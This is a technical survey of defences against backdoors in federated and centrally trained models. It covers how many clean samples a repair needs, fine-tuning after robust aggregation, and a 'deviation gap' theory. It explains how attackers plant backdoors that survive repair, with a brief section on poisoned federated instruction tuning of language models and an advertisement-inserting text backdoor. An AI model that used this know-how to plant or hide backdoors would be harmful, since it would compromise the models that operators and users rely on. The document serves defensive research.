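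The result depends on the two-point limit, since a defender who accepts a larger loss can train more aggressively and may need fewer images. Applying the same limit to the smaller experiments would change some of their conclusions. Latent-change reconstruction would pass on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 5% of the data but not with 1%, and it would fail on Tiny ImageNet at every size tested. In the distillation tests, plain fine-tuning would need 10% of the data, because it lost 2.35 points with 5%.

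A backdoor can have many targets without being hard to remove. Wei and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the trigger made the model label each class as the next one, so all ten classes were targets. With 2,500 clean images, their method reduced the ASR for a BadNets trigger to 1.02% and kept 90.69% accuracy. But that attack gives each class only one wrong label, whereas the ImageNet attacker can choose among 1,000 labels.

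The 40% figure comes from fine-tuning and may not apply to other repair methods. It is unclear whether the newer methods would do better. Latent-change reconstruction looks for one class with an unusually short shift, and if every class is a target, none may stand out. Iwahana and colleagues tried skipping that search and using a randomly chosen class's shift at each step. The average ASR stayed below 5% on all three datasets, but each attack had only one target. With 1,000 targets, each class's shift would rarely be used.

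### Percentages and images per class

A clean set of 1% means something different for each dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | 1% of the training data | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 270 to 390, depending on the split | 6 to 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 12,800 | 13 |

The GTSRB figures are averages, and the classes are very uneven. The rarest signs have only about 200 training images, so a random 1% would contain about two of each. Fine-tuning on two photographs can easily teach the model those photographs rather than the sign. The celebrity dataset that A and colleagues used is more extreme still. It has 5,559 pictures of 180 people, so 5% of an average person's pictures would be one or two. (They kept only the ten people with the most suitable pictures for each trigger.)

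Counting clean images per class explains some results that look inconsistent as percentages. Latent-change reconstruction lowered accuracy by 24 points with 1% of GTSRB, or six to nine images per class. Shared adversarial unlearning lowered it by a similar 20 to 27 points across three attacks with 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or five images per class. The per-class counts match more closely for plain fine-tuning, which needed 500 images per class (10% of the data) to stay within two points on CIFAR-10 and 512 (40%) on ImageNet-1K. This match may well be a coincidence, because the CIFAR-10 tests tried only four sample sizes and the attacks were very different.

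The number of images per class doesn't fully explain the losses, though. With five images per class on Tiny ImageNet, latent-change reconstruction lost only 5.4 points, probably in part because $\beta$ was small. With 50 per class, it lost 7.1 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3.1 on CIFAR-10.

The method can matter more than either count. Guan and colleagues repaired a GTSRB model with one image per class, which reduced the ASR to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. They used the images mainly to measure the effect of a reconstructed trigger and left about 99% of the neurons in place, so the model had little to relearn. Takano and Nakamura also got better results from their 60 labelled images when they retrained only the final layer. However, Guan and colleagues' method depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger. The trigger in their BadNets tests was a coloured square, which should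 be easier to reconstruct than a faint change to the whole image.

The same number of clean images can give opposite results, even on the same dataset and against attacks with the same name. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets attack to 0.8%. Wei and colleagues got 57.13%, and Iwahana and colleagues, who used a picture of a sunflower as the trigger, got 100%. For a defender planning a clean set, the number of images in the rarest class and results for a similar attack are better guides than a percentage from a paper.

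### What may change in a federated model

These experiments usually use 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, as the clean set. That is already slightly more than the client-share rule allows with 20 clients.

A federated server's clean images may also match the training data less well. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the two come from the same distribution, which a federated server can't confirm. If its clean set lacks some classes, the server can't calculate prototypes for them.

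Repair may still work when a larger share of the data is poisoned. Wei and colleagues poisoned up to half of the CIFAR-10 training images. At 40%, the same share as eight malicious clients out of 20, their method still reduced the ASR for a BadNets trigger from 97.78% to 1.72%. But a malicious client controls its own training as well as its data, so it can try to place the backdoor where clean data will have little effect on it.

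## How many clean samples repair a federated model

In a federation of 20 clients training a CIFAR-10 classifier, 2,000 clean images repaired the model with a moderate loss of accuracy, if the server had also combined the clients' updates with a suitable robust rule. With 500 images, the model lost far more accuracy, but the backdoor often became weaker. Both results come from Fenaux and colleagues, who seem to be the only researchers to have varied the number of clean images used to repair a federated model. They changed other settings too, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the number of images.

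### 500 images against 2,000

The first version of their paper compares the two clean-set sizes in 40 situations, which cover five ways of combining updates (plain averaging and four robust rules), two triggers (pixel and blended), and 1, 2, 4 or 8 malicious clients. Each result is an average of three runs. At both sizes, the server repaired the model by running clipped super-fine-tuning (CSFT) for 100 passes over the clean set. CSFT varies the learning rate sharply and caps each gradient.

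The table shows one of these situations, in which the server used Krum and eight clients planted a pixel trigger.

| | 2,000 clean images | 500 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before repair | 79.90% | 80.19% |
| Accuracy after repair | 75.98% | 63.40% |
| Accuracy lost | 3.92 points | 16.79 points |
| ASR after repair | 36.28% | 20.15% |

The small difference in accuracy before repair may be due to chance, or to clients keeping slightly more images when the server takes only 500.

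On the 10,000 test images, the model repaired with 2,000 images makes about 2,400 mistakes, and the one repaired with 500 makes about 3,660. The attacker succeeds on about 363 of every 1,000 triggered images with the 2,000-image model and 202 with the 500-image model. Both models count as defended under the 50% threshold, but neither is free of the backdoor. If the 500-image model's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 4% of the images, but the attacker's class gets 20% of the triggered images.

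For most uses, the smaller set is the worse choice. Suppose 1% of inputs carry the trigger. Using 500 clean images instead of 2,000 adds 12.6 mistakes per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents 16.1 successful attacks per 100 triggered ones. Because ordinary inputs are 99 times as common, the smaller set is better only if a successful attack does more than about 77 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could be true of a stop sign, where misreading it may kill someone, but an ASR of 20% would then be unacceptable too.

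The damaged model's 63.40% accuracy is about what classifiers trained from scratch on 2,500 images reached in the attention-graph distillation tests. A server with only 500 images probably couldn't train one that accurate alone, so the damaged model may still be useful to it.

Inspecting the extra 1,500 images would add about two hours, plus whatever it takes to collect them. Having them can't make the repair worse, because the server can pick 500 of its 2,000 clean images at random, repair the model with those and use the rest to measure accuracy. So even if repairing with 500 images removes backdoors better than repairing with 2,000, that is no reason to collect fewer.

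### Why fewer images removed more backdoors

As in the Krum example, repairing a model with 500 clean images removed more backdoors than repairing it with 2,000 under three of the four robust rules. This is surprising because a larger clean set should let the server change the model more without ruining it.

Fenaux and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which happens when a model learns the particular images it is trained on instead of what they have in common. Many different settings of the weights can classify 500 images correctly, and most of them preserve little of what the model learned from the clients' data. If training ends at one of those settings, the model forgets a lot about other images and may also forget the backdoor.

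Overfitting is a good explanation for the lost accuracy. Takano and Nakamura retrained only the final layer of their model to avoid overfitting, and got better accuracy. But their attack had no trigger, so this result is not evidence of whether overfitting removes backdoors.

Overfitting could just as well protect the backdoor. Once a model has memorised its clean set, the gradients become tiny, so further training probably removes little of what remains of the backdoor. A model memorises 500 images sooner than 2,000, so training on the smaller set could stop removing the backdoor earlier.

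Results from centrally trained models don't support the explanation either. When Wei and colleagues varied the size of the clean set, a smaller set didn't remove more of the BadNets backdoor. A smaller set also didn't improve plain fine-tuning in the distillation tests. However, these tests used different repair methods, and the attack success rate in Wei and colleagues' tests was already too low to fall much further.

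The smaller set of clean samples did not help much when the server used plain averaging, because one malicious client's pixel backdoor survived the repair with both the smaller and the larger set.

Fenaux and colleagues also used different clipping thresholds for the two sizes, 1 or 2 for 2,000 images and 5 or 10 for 500, depending on the aggregation rule. They had found that the best threshold depends mainly on the number of clean images, so tuning it for each size was sensible. But a higher threshold allows longer steps, which can damage both the backdoor and the model's performance on its ordinary task.

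The number of steps also differed, since a hundred passes over 2,000 images take about four times as many steps as a hundred passes over 500. The table shows how the two differences combine in the first ten passes, when the learning rate is high. Its figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume batches of 256 images and short learning-rate cycles with the original peak of 0.1.

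| | 2,000 clean images | 500 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping threshold | 1 or 2 | 5 or 10 |
| Steps in the first ten passes | 80 | 20 |
| Longest possible step | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.5 or 1.0 |
| Farthest the weights can move in total | 4 or 8 | 5 or 10 |

The last row assumes that every step points the same way, which never happens in practice. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance would grow only with the square root of their number:

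$$\text{distance} \approx \eta_{\text{rms}}\, C\,\sqrt{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the threshold and $\eta_{\text{rms}}$ is a typical learning rate, about 0.058 for this cycle. The weights would move by about 0.5 or 1.0 with 2,000 images, and by about 1.3 or 2.6 with 500. So the repair with 500 images could move the model between 1.25 and 5 times as far, if the gradients are long enough to exceed the threshold. This difference might explain why both accuracy and ASR were lower, without any overfitting.

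The threshold test on models trained with plain averaging seems to confirm this, since thresholds of 5 and 10 removed one client's backdoor with 2,000 images, while a threshold of 2 in the main comparison did not. But the difference may be due to a stronger attack in the main comparison, where the attacker scaled up its updates so that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. The later version of the paper describes the backdoor in the threshold test as non-adaptive.

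The accuracy with 500 images may also have been lower than necessary because the model took fewer training steps. In the later version, Fenaux and colleagues recorded which of the 100 passes gave the highest accuracy for three aggregation rules and four numbers of malicious clients. In all 12 cases, it was one of the last ten. Accuracy was apparently still rising slowly when training stopped, and a model that had taken only a quarter as many steps might have had more room to improve. But the learning rate is very low by then, so more passes would probably recover only a small part of the 16.79 points.

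A fairer test would repair the same Krum-trained models with 500 and with 2,000 images, using the same thresholds and number of steps. If 500 images still left a lower ASR, overfitting would be a much better explanation. If the difference disappeared, a server with 2,000 images could raise its threshold to lower the ASR, and might lose less accuracy than a server with 500.

### From 100 images to 5,000

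Fenaux and colleagues also repaired Krum-trained models with clean sets of 100 to 5,000 images. As the sets grew, accuracy rose steeply at first and then much more slowly. The table shows each gain divided by the number of images added. Its middle row comes from the earlier comparison, which used eight malicious clients, and the other two rows come from this experiment.

| Change in clean set | Images per class | Accuracy gained | Gain per 100 added images |
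|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 10 to 50 | 25.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 500 to 2,000 | 50 to 200 | 12.6 points | 0.84 points |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 200 to 500 | 2.3 points | 0.08 points |

Adding an image to a very small set helps about 80 times as much as adding one to a set of 2,000. If the models repaired with 500 images were about as accurate as in the earlier comparison, those repaired with 100 images were only about 38% accurate, and few people would use them.

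The later version repeats the sweep for Krum and two other rules, FLAME and Multi-Metrics, with eight malicious clients and five runs at each size. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a clean set of 4%, or 2,000 images, works almost as well as any larger one.

"Almost" fairly describes the number of points gained, but the gain is larger relative to the damage that the repair does. With 2,000 images, the repair in the Krum example lowered accuracy by 3.92 points, and a gain of 2.3 points would recover more than half of that. Accuracy levels off partly because there is little left to recover, so 3,000 more images might still be worthwhile for a server that needs every point. With that many, however, its operator should check again whether the server needs the federation.

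The ASR shows no such clear trend. Its average stayed below 50% at every size in the first sweep, even with 100 images, but results varied widely between runs, and one with 100 images ended at 67.7%. Overfitting should be worst with so few images, so if it removed backdoors, the ASR should have been lowest there. That one run can't show whether overfitting removes backdoors, though, because a badly damaged model may give the attacker's label to many images whether or not they carry the trigger.

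A server trains and repairs one model, which could be the one at 67.7% even when the average is below 50%. There are too few runs to show how often this happens. Even if all five repairs at some size succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, because at that rate five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). With three successes in three runs, it could be as high as 63%.

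The averages are also uncertain. With three runs, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average. If the standard deviation between repairs were 10 percentage points, the interval around an average ASR of 36.28% would run from about 11% to 61%.

The two versions of the paper give an idea of how much the ASR can change. For Krum with eight malicious clients and 2,000 clean images, the first version reports an ASR of 36.28% after repair, and the later one 26.87%. The accuracy before repair is 79.90% in both, so Fenaux and colleagues may have repaired the same trained models again, perhaps with slightly different settings. This 9.4-point change is more than half of the 16.1-point difference in ASR between 500 and 2,000 images. The accuracy after repair hardly changed, from 75.98% to 76.03%. The evidence that more images preserve accuracy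 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fewer images remove backdoors.

The sweep has another weakness if the best threshold depends on the number of images. A single threshold would favour the sizes it suits, while changing the threshold with the size would create the same problem as in the comparison of 500 and 2,000 images. A server that wants to use 1,000 images has to choose a threshold between the published ones, and it can't measure the ASR to tune that choice because it doesn't know the trigger.

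It is also unclear whether the levelling off at 2,000 images depends on the total or on the 200 images per class. If it depends on the number per class, the equivalent for a task with 100 classes would be 20,000 images, which is 40% of CIFAR-100 and far more than one of 20 clients would hold.

### Why judging clients takes less data

Other researchers have varied the amount of clean data on a federated server, but their servers used it to judge clients' updates during training. These defences need little clean data.

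*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) proposes MASA, a defence in which the server uses clean images to make each client's model unlearn the ordinary task. Models with a backdoor tend to show larger errors during this process, and the server excludes them. MASA uses 500 clean images by default, or 1% of the training data. When all clients had similar data, it worked almost as well with 50. When their data differed, it remained effective with as few as 125 images but was much weaker below that.

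The defence in *Defending the Edge* (2025) looks for clients whose models represent clean images in an unusual way. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID clients and the Neurotoxin attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.63% with 32 clean images and 1.35% with 64, and results were stable from 64 to 512 images. The images didn't have to show the same kinds of object as the training data. With 64 images from CIFAR-100, the ASR was 3.64% and accuracy was 84.47%, compared with 87.26% for images from CIFAR-10.

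Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, study a server that weights each client by how well its gradient agrees with one computed on trusted data. In its simplest form, the weight of client $i$ is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\max(\langle g_i, g_0\rangle,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\langle g_j, g_0\rangle,\,0)}$$

where $g_i$ is the client's gradient, $g_0$ is the server's, and $\langle g_i, g_0\rangle$ is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. A client that pushes the model the opposite way gets a weight of zero. The attackers in the experiment trained on wrong labels and didn't plant a backdoor.

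The federated model's accuracy was 91.3% with 1,500 trusted images and 89.4% with 100, a drop of less than two points. Models trained on the trusted images alone reached 60.9% with 1,500 and at most 28.7% with 100, so the clients added more accuracy when the trusted set was smaller. In the repair experiments, a proportionally smaller cut in the clean set, from 500 images to 100, lowered accuracy by 25.3 points.

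Judging clients requires much less of the server's clean images than repairing the model does. To judge clients, the server uses the images only to estimate one direction, or a score for each client, and the clients' own data still train the model. In a repair, the images have to preserve the model's performance on the whole ordinary task while a high learning rate changes millions of weights, and the model may get worse at anything they don't cover.

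The mathematics in Shestakov and colleagues shows what more trusted data can do for a server that judges clients. They assume that the server's gradient is close to the honest clients' average gradient $\nabla f$:

$$\lVert \nabla f_0 - \nabla f\rVert^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1 \lVert \nabla f\rVert^2$$

Here $\nabla f_0$ is the gradient on the trusted data, and $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ measure the mismatch. Their guarantee limits the average of $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ during training, which would be zero if the honest clients' data no longer changed the model. If the updates aren't compressed, the limit includes a term $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$ that doesn't shrink with longer training. If the trusted images are a random sample of the same kind of data as the clients', collecting twice as many should roughly halve the squared error in the gradient. If they come from a different source, part of the mismatch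 will remain however many are collected.

A server that plans both to judge clients and to repair the finished model should therefore size its clean set for the repair. A set large enough for repair will usually be more than large enough for judging updates, at least against the attacks in these tests.

### Few other tests, and almost none on text

Clean-set size is little studied partly because many researchers assume the server has no clean data. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences for image and text models. They exclude clean data on the server because they consider it contrary to the privacy guarantees of federated learning. Only one of the 17 defences works on the model after aggregation. Excluding clean data makes the defences easier to compare, but it also means the benchmark can't show how many clean examples a repair needs.

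The direct evidence on the size of the clean set therefore comes from one group's experiments with small images. The nearest equivalent to server-side repair for text is in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), where clients jointly trained a large language model to follow instructions and malicious clients trained it to answer harmful requests. The attack reduced the model's safety score by up to 70 points. Six existing defences recovered at most 4 points, because updates that teach a model to answer harmful questions in detail look much like updates that teach it to answer harmless ones.

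The server then fine-tuned the finished model on a mixture of harmful requests with safe replies and ordinary requests with helpful ones. These examples could come from an existing dataset or be written by a language model, even the damaged model itself if the prompt included a reminder to be safe. The repair recovered up to 69 points. Ye and colleagues varied the length of the repair from 100 to 500 steps, but not the number of examples.

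This attack is also easier to repair than a backdoor because it has no secret trigger. The server can write the kind of request that causes the bad behaviour and show the model the right reply. It can't do this for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, so it would probably need more examples or a more aggressive repair.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests clean fine-tuning against a text backdoor, but in its experiment the server is the attacker. The server plants a backdoor that makes a question-answering model insert advertisements, and the clients fine-tune the finished model on their own clean data. Each step uses five question-answer pairs, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls gradually with more steps. A hundred steps would use at most 500 distinct pairs. Since more steps can also mean more distinct pairs, the experiment doesn't show whether a client with only 50 pairs could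 get the same result by going through them ten times.

Other recent work on text focuses on aggregation, the step where the server combines updates. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tests Krum and two other defences that act during this step. Krum and one of the others kept the ASR close to zero as long as most clients were clean, but none of the three repairs a finished model.

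The figure of 2,000 would be hard to apply to text even if the repair worked the same way. A CIFAR-10 image has one of ten labels, while a language model's reply may contain hundreds of words, and the model learns from each of them. So 2,000 long replies could teach a model much more than 2,000 labelled images, or much less if they all covered the same few subjects.

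## Strongly embedded backdoors and the need for robust aggregation

A clean set of 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, repairs some federated models but leaves others almost as badly backdoored as before. When the server combined updates by plain averaging, a single malicious client out of 20 could plant a pixel trigger that still worked on 87.47% of triggered images after clipped super-fine-tuning (CSFT). When the server used a suitable robust aggregation rule during training and then ran the same repair, even eight malicious clients failed. Fenaux and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. This explanation fits most of their results for combined defences, but several results in the first version of their paper contradict it.

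### Update deviation and the gap argument

The update deviation $\delta$ is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update in a given round. With $N$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, it is

$$\delta=\left\lVert\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}}\Delta_k\Big]\right\rVert_2$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over the randomness in the data and the training. Take a model with only two weights. If the honest clients change them by 0.1 and 0.2 on average and the malicious clients by 0.4 and 0.6, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and $\delta$ is 0.5.

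The argument has two halves. Honest clients are the majority, so malicious updates stand out more the further they are from the honest ones. For each robust rule there should therefore be a limit $\delta_1$ above which it stops any backdoor. Fine-tuning has the opposite strength. It has to undo whatever the attacker did to the weights, and a small change is easier to undo without ruining benign accuracy. For each repair method there should be a limit $\delta_2$ below which it removes any backdoor. Against a server that uses both, an attacker can succeed only if

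$$\delta_2\le\delta\le\delta_1$$

Suppose $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3. An attacker with a deviation of 4 gets through because 4 lies between the two values. If a stricter rule lowers $\delta_1$ to 2, no gap is left to exploit. The server could also close the gap by raising $\delta_2$ above 5, which a larger clean set may help it do.

Fenaux and colleagues present this argument as propositions and corollaries, but it is less rigorous than that format suggests. They support the two trends with informal reasoning, and the limits don't follow from the trends. For example, the attack success rate (ASR) could fall steadily as $\delta$ grows and then level off at 60%, in which case there would be no $\delta_1$. If both limits exist and the two defences don't interfere with each other, the attacker does have to be in the gap. They present the claim that some pair of defences closes the gap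 completely as a conjecture.

Norm bounding is a problem for the first half. It scales an oversized update down to the cap without changing its direction, so an enormous update does as much harm as one in the same direction that just fits. In the first version of the paper, eight malicious clients succeeded at every cap tested, and the tightest caps reduced accuracy by up to 20%. There seems to be no $\delta_1$ for norm bounding with eight attackers.

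The definition of $\delta$ doesn't fully capture how much malicious updates stand out. Two malicious clients that push in opposite directions can have a $\delta$ of zero, although each is an obvious outlier. A deviation of 0.5 may be conspicuous when clients have similar data but ordinary when their data differ. A server also can't calculate $\delta$, because it doesn't know which updates are malicious.

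### Attackers who know the rule

Fenaux and colleagues tested the idea with their strongest attackers, who know the defence and see every honest update. Broadly, these attackers push their updates as far from the honest ones as the rule tolerates. The later version of the paper reports that such attackers broke 13 existing defences, controlling at most four of the 20 clients in each case and only one in some.

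The combined defences use a robust rule during training, followed by CSFT. Besides norm bounding and Krum, which scores each update by its total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, the rules are:

- FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the suspicious ones, shortens the rest to the median length and adds a little random noise.
- Multi-Metrics scores each update on several measures of distance and drops the outliers.
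- Median-of-means averages the clients in random groups and takes the median of those averages for each weight.

In the later version, with eight malicious clients and 2,000 clean images, the ASR after repair is 13.66% for FLAME, 26.87% for Krum and 35.51% for Multi-Metrics. The table compares the other rules as the number of malicious clients grows. Its figures are for the pixel trigger and come from the first version, where Krum did somewhat worse with eight clients.

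| Rule during training | ASR, 1 malicious client | ASR, 2 | ASR, 4 | ASR, 8 | Accuracy after repair, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 98.7% | 82.2% |
| Median-of-means | 4.8% | 84.7% | 96.7% | 90.8% | 81.8% |
| Norm bounding | 17.3% | 40.3% | 67.9% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Krum | 11.7% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 76.0% |

The Krum row is good evidence that neither defence is enough without the other. Krum alone failed against one malicious client, leaving an ASR of 96.94%, and CSFT alone left 87.5%, but together they reduced it to 11.7%. Krum selected the malicious update in every round, so one client effectively determined the global model. But the update had to stay close to the honest average to be selected, and the backdoor it planted was apparently weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

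Median-of-means looks excellent against one malicious client only because the attack never took hold, and it fails against two. Two clients can shift the median of each weight only slightly, but they can shift every weight at once. The network in these tests has roughly 11 million weights, so a shift of 0.001 in each moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 3.3.

FLAME's success is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues tested it without any repair, on 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of whom took part in each round. Against an ordinary fixed trigger, the ASR was 84.2%. In rounds with at least one malicious client, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious, whereas flagging clients at random would have been right about 15% of the time. If FLAME's detection is that poor in the smaller federation too, its shortening of updates and added noise must account for most of its success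 there. Yet norm bounding also shortens updates, and it failed against four clients. FLAME's lead over Krum may also be partly luck, since Krum's figure changed by more than nine points between the two versions of the paper.

### What the robust rule costs

After repair, the Krum-trained model in the table is about six points less accurate than the one trained with plain averaging. Its accuracy is 8.66 points below the 84.64% of an undefended, unrepaired model, with 4.74 points lost to Krum and 3.92 to fine-tuning.

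Those figures probably make Krum look better than it is. Krum normally discards 19 of the 20 updates in each round, so the model learns from one client at a time. A malicious update that imitates the honest average carries more of what all the clients learned than a single honest update does, and Fenaux and colleagues found that it improved accuracy. When eight clients attacked without adapting to Krum, Krum kept the backdoor out (the ASR was 3.14%), but the model's accuracy before repair was only 69.66%, compared with 84.70% under plain averaging. Fine-tuning raised the Krum model's accuracy to 73.94%.

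That is only about five points better than the best classifier trained from scratch on 2,500 images in the distillation tests. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a server that runs Krum may gain little from federation even if it never faces a clever attack. FLAME and Multi-Metrics should waste less because they average many updates.

Norm bounding gives the most accurate repaired models. It is also the easiest of these rules to combine with secure aggregation, because clients can prove cryptographically that an update's norm is below the cap without revealing the update. A server that must not see individual updates may therefore have to use norm bounding, which, with 2,000 clean images, protected the model against two malicious clients but not four.

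### Uneven client data and handwritten digits

Robust aggregation is harder when client data are non-IID, because malicious updates are harder to detect. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, point out that robust aggregation rules usually assume similar data on every client, and that a rule strict enough to stop a backdoor can seriously slow ordinary learning.

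Fenaux and colleagues tested Krum with CSFT on a non-IID version of CIFAR-10. They divided the images among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which gave clients markedly different mixtures of classes. Without CSFT, Krum failed to stop the attack for all four numbers of malicious clients, with an ASR between 96.76% and 99.99%. After CSFT, the ASR was below 50% in every case and accuracy was between 72.55% and 74.28%.

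The server, however, seems to have kept an easy, balanced clean set even when the clients' data was uneven. Fenaux and colleagues describe the set as a sample from the overall data distribution and mention no change for the non-IID test. A random draw of 2,000 images contains about 200 of each class, whereas a client's share could be mostly cats and lorries.

This may also explain why repair raised accuracy by as much as 3.49 points in that test. Krum adopts one update per round, and that update is biased towards the classes most common in its sender's data. Fine-tuning on a balanced set would correct this bias, but fine-tuning on a skewed set would not and might add another. If the server counts as one more trusted client, a fair non-IID test would give it data as uneven as any other client's. Until someone runs that test, the result supports using Krum and CSFT on uneven client data only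 when the server's own data represent all the clients' data.

On MNIST, repair with 2,400 clean digits lowered accuracy by at most 0.59 points. The ASR after repair was 8.63%, 13.73%, 13.36% and 23.91% with one, two, four and eight malicious clients. These rates are similar to those for CIFAR-10, but they are a worse result because the MNIST model rarely misclassifies ordinary digits. With eight malicious clients, its accuracy on them was 97.90%, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it would give any particular wrong answer about 0.23% of the time. With the trigger, it gave the attacker's answer about a hundred times as often. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form, although it counts as removed under the 50% threshold.

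### Model replacement, the wrong way round

The first version of *Hammer and Anvil* also tried attacks designed by other researchers, which test the theory directly. Fenaux and colleagues classify model replacement, which scales up its updates, as a large-deviation attack and Neurotoxin as a small-deviation one. Under the theory, fine-tuning alone should remove Neurotoxin but struggle to remove model replacement. The table shows the results with plain averaging, 2,000 clean images and eight malicious clients.

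| Attack | Deviation, according to the theory | ASR before repair | ASR after CSFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement, pixel trigger | Large | 99.84% | 6.29% |
| Model replacement, blended trigger | Large | 98.08% | 3.52% |
| Neurotoxin, pixel trigger | Small | 100.00% | 99.04% |
| Neurotoxin, blended trigger | Small | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Baseline attack, BadNets trigger | Not stated | 100.00% | 99.26% |

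The result is the opposite of the prediction, by a large margin. The baseline further weakens the theory because it appears to use constrain-and-scale, which trains malicious clients to stay close to ordinary updates, so its deviation was probably modest too. Fenaux and colleagues note that fine-tuning alone failed against four of the seven attacks they tried, but they don't discuss which four.

Krum didn't behave as predicted either, even though it should handle large deviations well. Under model replacement with the pixel trigger, the Krum-trained model had 10% accuracy and a 100% ASR before repair, which means it gave the attacker's label to every input. CSFT then raised its accuracy to 73.38% and lowered the ASR to 14.34%.

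Dao and colleagues found the same weakness independently. They compared an attack spread over many rounds with one in which malicious clients scale their updates and act in a single round. The figures are ASRs on CIFAR-10 for a fixed trigger, with no repair. (Trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each weight before averaging.)

| Rule | Many rounds, unscaled | One round, scaled |
|---|---|---|
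| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Consistent with the theory, trimmed mean and norm bounding stop the large updates much better than the small ones. Krum does the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum favors updates that are close to others.

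That explanation is incomplete for the federation of 20. With eight malicious clients, Krum scores each update by its distances to its ten nearest neighbours ($N-m-2$). A malicious update has only seven malicious companions, so at least three of its ten neighbours are honest and far away, while an honest update has eleven honest companions. Krum should therefore select an honest update, so the attack or the implementation must differ from what this argument assumes.

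### Duration and the number of attackers

Fenaux and colleagues mention the duration of an attack and the share of malicious clients as further properties of a backdoor, but they build the theory on $\delta$ alone. A short calculation shows why the other two could matter more. If $h$ is the average honest update and $a$ the average malicious one, plain averaging gives

$$\frac{N-m}{N}\,h+\frac{m}{N}\,a \;=\; h+\frac{m}{N}\,(a-h)$$

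In each round they take part in, the attackers therefore move the model a distance of $m\delta/N$ from where the honest clients alone would have put it. Over $R$ rounds, the total can reach $Rm\delta/N$ if every push points the same way and the honest clients undo none of it.

Suppose that one of 20 clients attacks in a single round with a deviation of 40. This moves the model by 2. If eight of the clients instead attack in each of 100 rounds with a deviation of only 0.5, they move the model by 0.2 per round. Over all the rounds, they could move it by up to 20, which is ten times as far as the first attack with an eightieth of the deviation.

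Model replacement in its original form takes a single round. If the attackers in these tests used it that way, they added the backdoor late, to a model that had already learned its ordinary task. A backdoor trained in from the start has time to become part of the model, because the honest clients adjust their weights around it in every round. Wehbi and colleagues attribute failed repairs to this entanglement, in which the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and a single $\delta$ for one round doesn't measure it.

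One experiment by Dao and colleagues supports this. When the server applied only a tenth of each averaged update, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, but the backdoor lasted longer once the attack stopped. This is weak evidence about duration because the smaller steps also slowed the honest clients who were overwriting the backdoor. Spreading an attack out can also help hide it. Zeng and colleagues found that models attacked on and off over several rounds were indistinguishable from normal ones in both their low-level and high-level representations.

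There is better evidence that the number of malicious clients matters. In the tests of clipping thresholds, CSFT alone removed an ordinary BadNets backdoor planted by one client but not one planted by eight. Since $\delta$ is an average over the malicious clients, it should be roughly the same in both cases if they all train in the same way. Their weight in the total, however, rose from 5% to 40%. But if eight clients carried out both model replacement and Neurotoxin, the number of clients can't explain why model replacement was so much easier to remove.

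The replaced models may also have been easier to repair because they were already damaged. With the pixel trigger, their accuracy before repair was 78.08%, compared with 84.70% for the baseline attack, so their gradients on clean images were probably larger. The evidence is weaker for the blended trigger, where accuracy before repair was 81.83%. An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing $\delta$ and the number of malicious clients and varying only how many rounds they attack in.

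### Attacks that the tests leave out

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a defence that beats an attacker with full information will also beat any weaker one. This holds if the attackers they tested made the best use of what they knew. Those attackers took part in every round and controlled up to eight clients, so the tests are demanding even if the length of an attack and the number of clients matter more than deviation. But the attackers aimed for the largest deviation that the aggregation rule would tolerate, on the theory that this is what makes a backdoor survive fine-tuning. If that theory is wrong, an attacker who aimed directly at surviving fine-tuning might do better.

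Fang and Chen's attack gives some reason to worry. With four of 20 clients malicious, it got past three repair methods on CIFAR-10, two based on distillation and one on pruning. It did so even though it doesn't scale its updates and changes mainly a small part of the model, which should make the backdoor easy to remove. Fang and Chen didn't test the attack against CSFT, with or without a robust aggregation rule.

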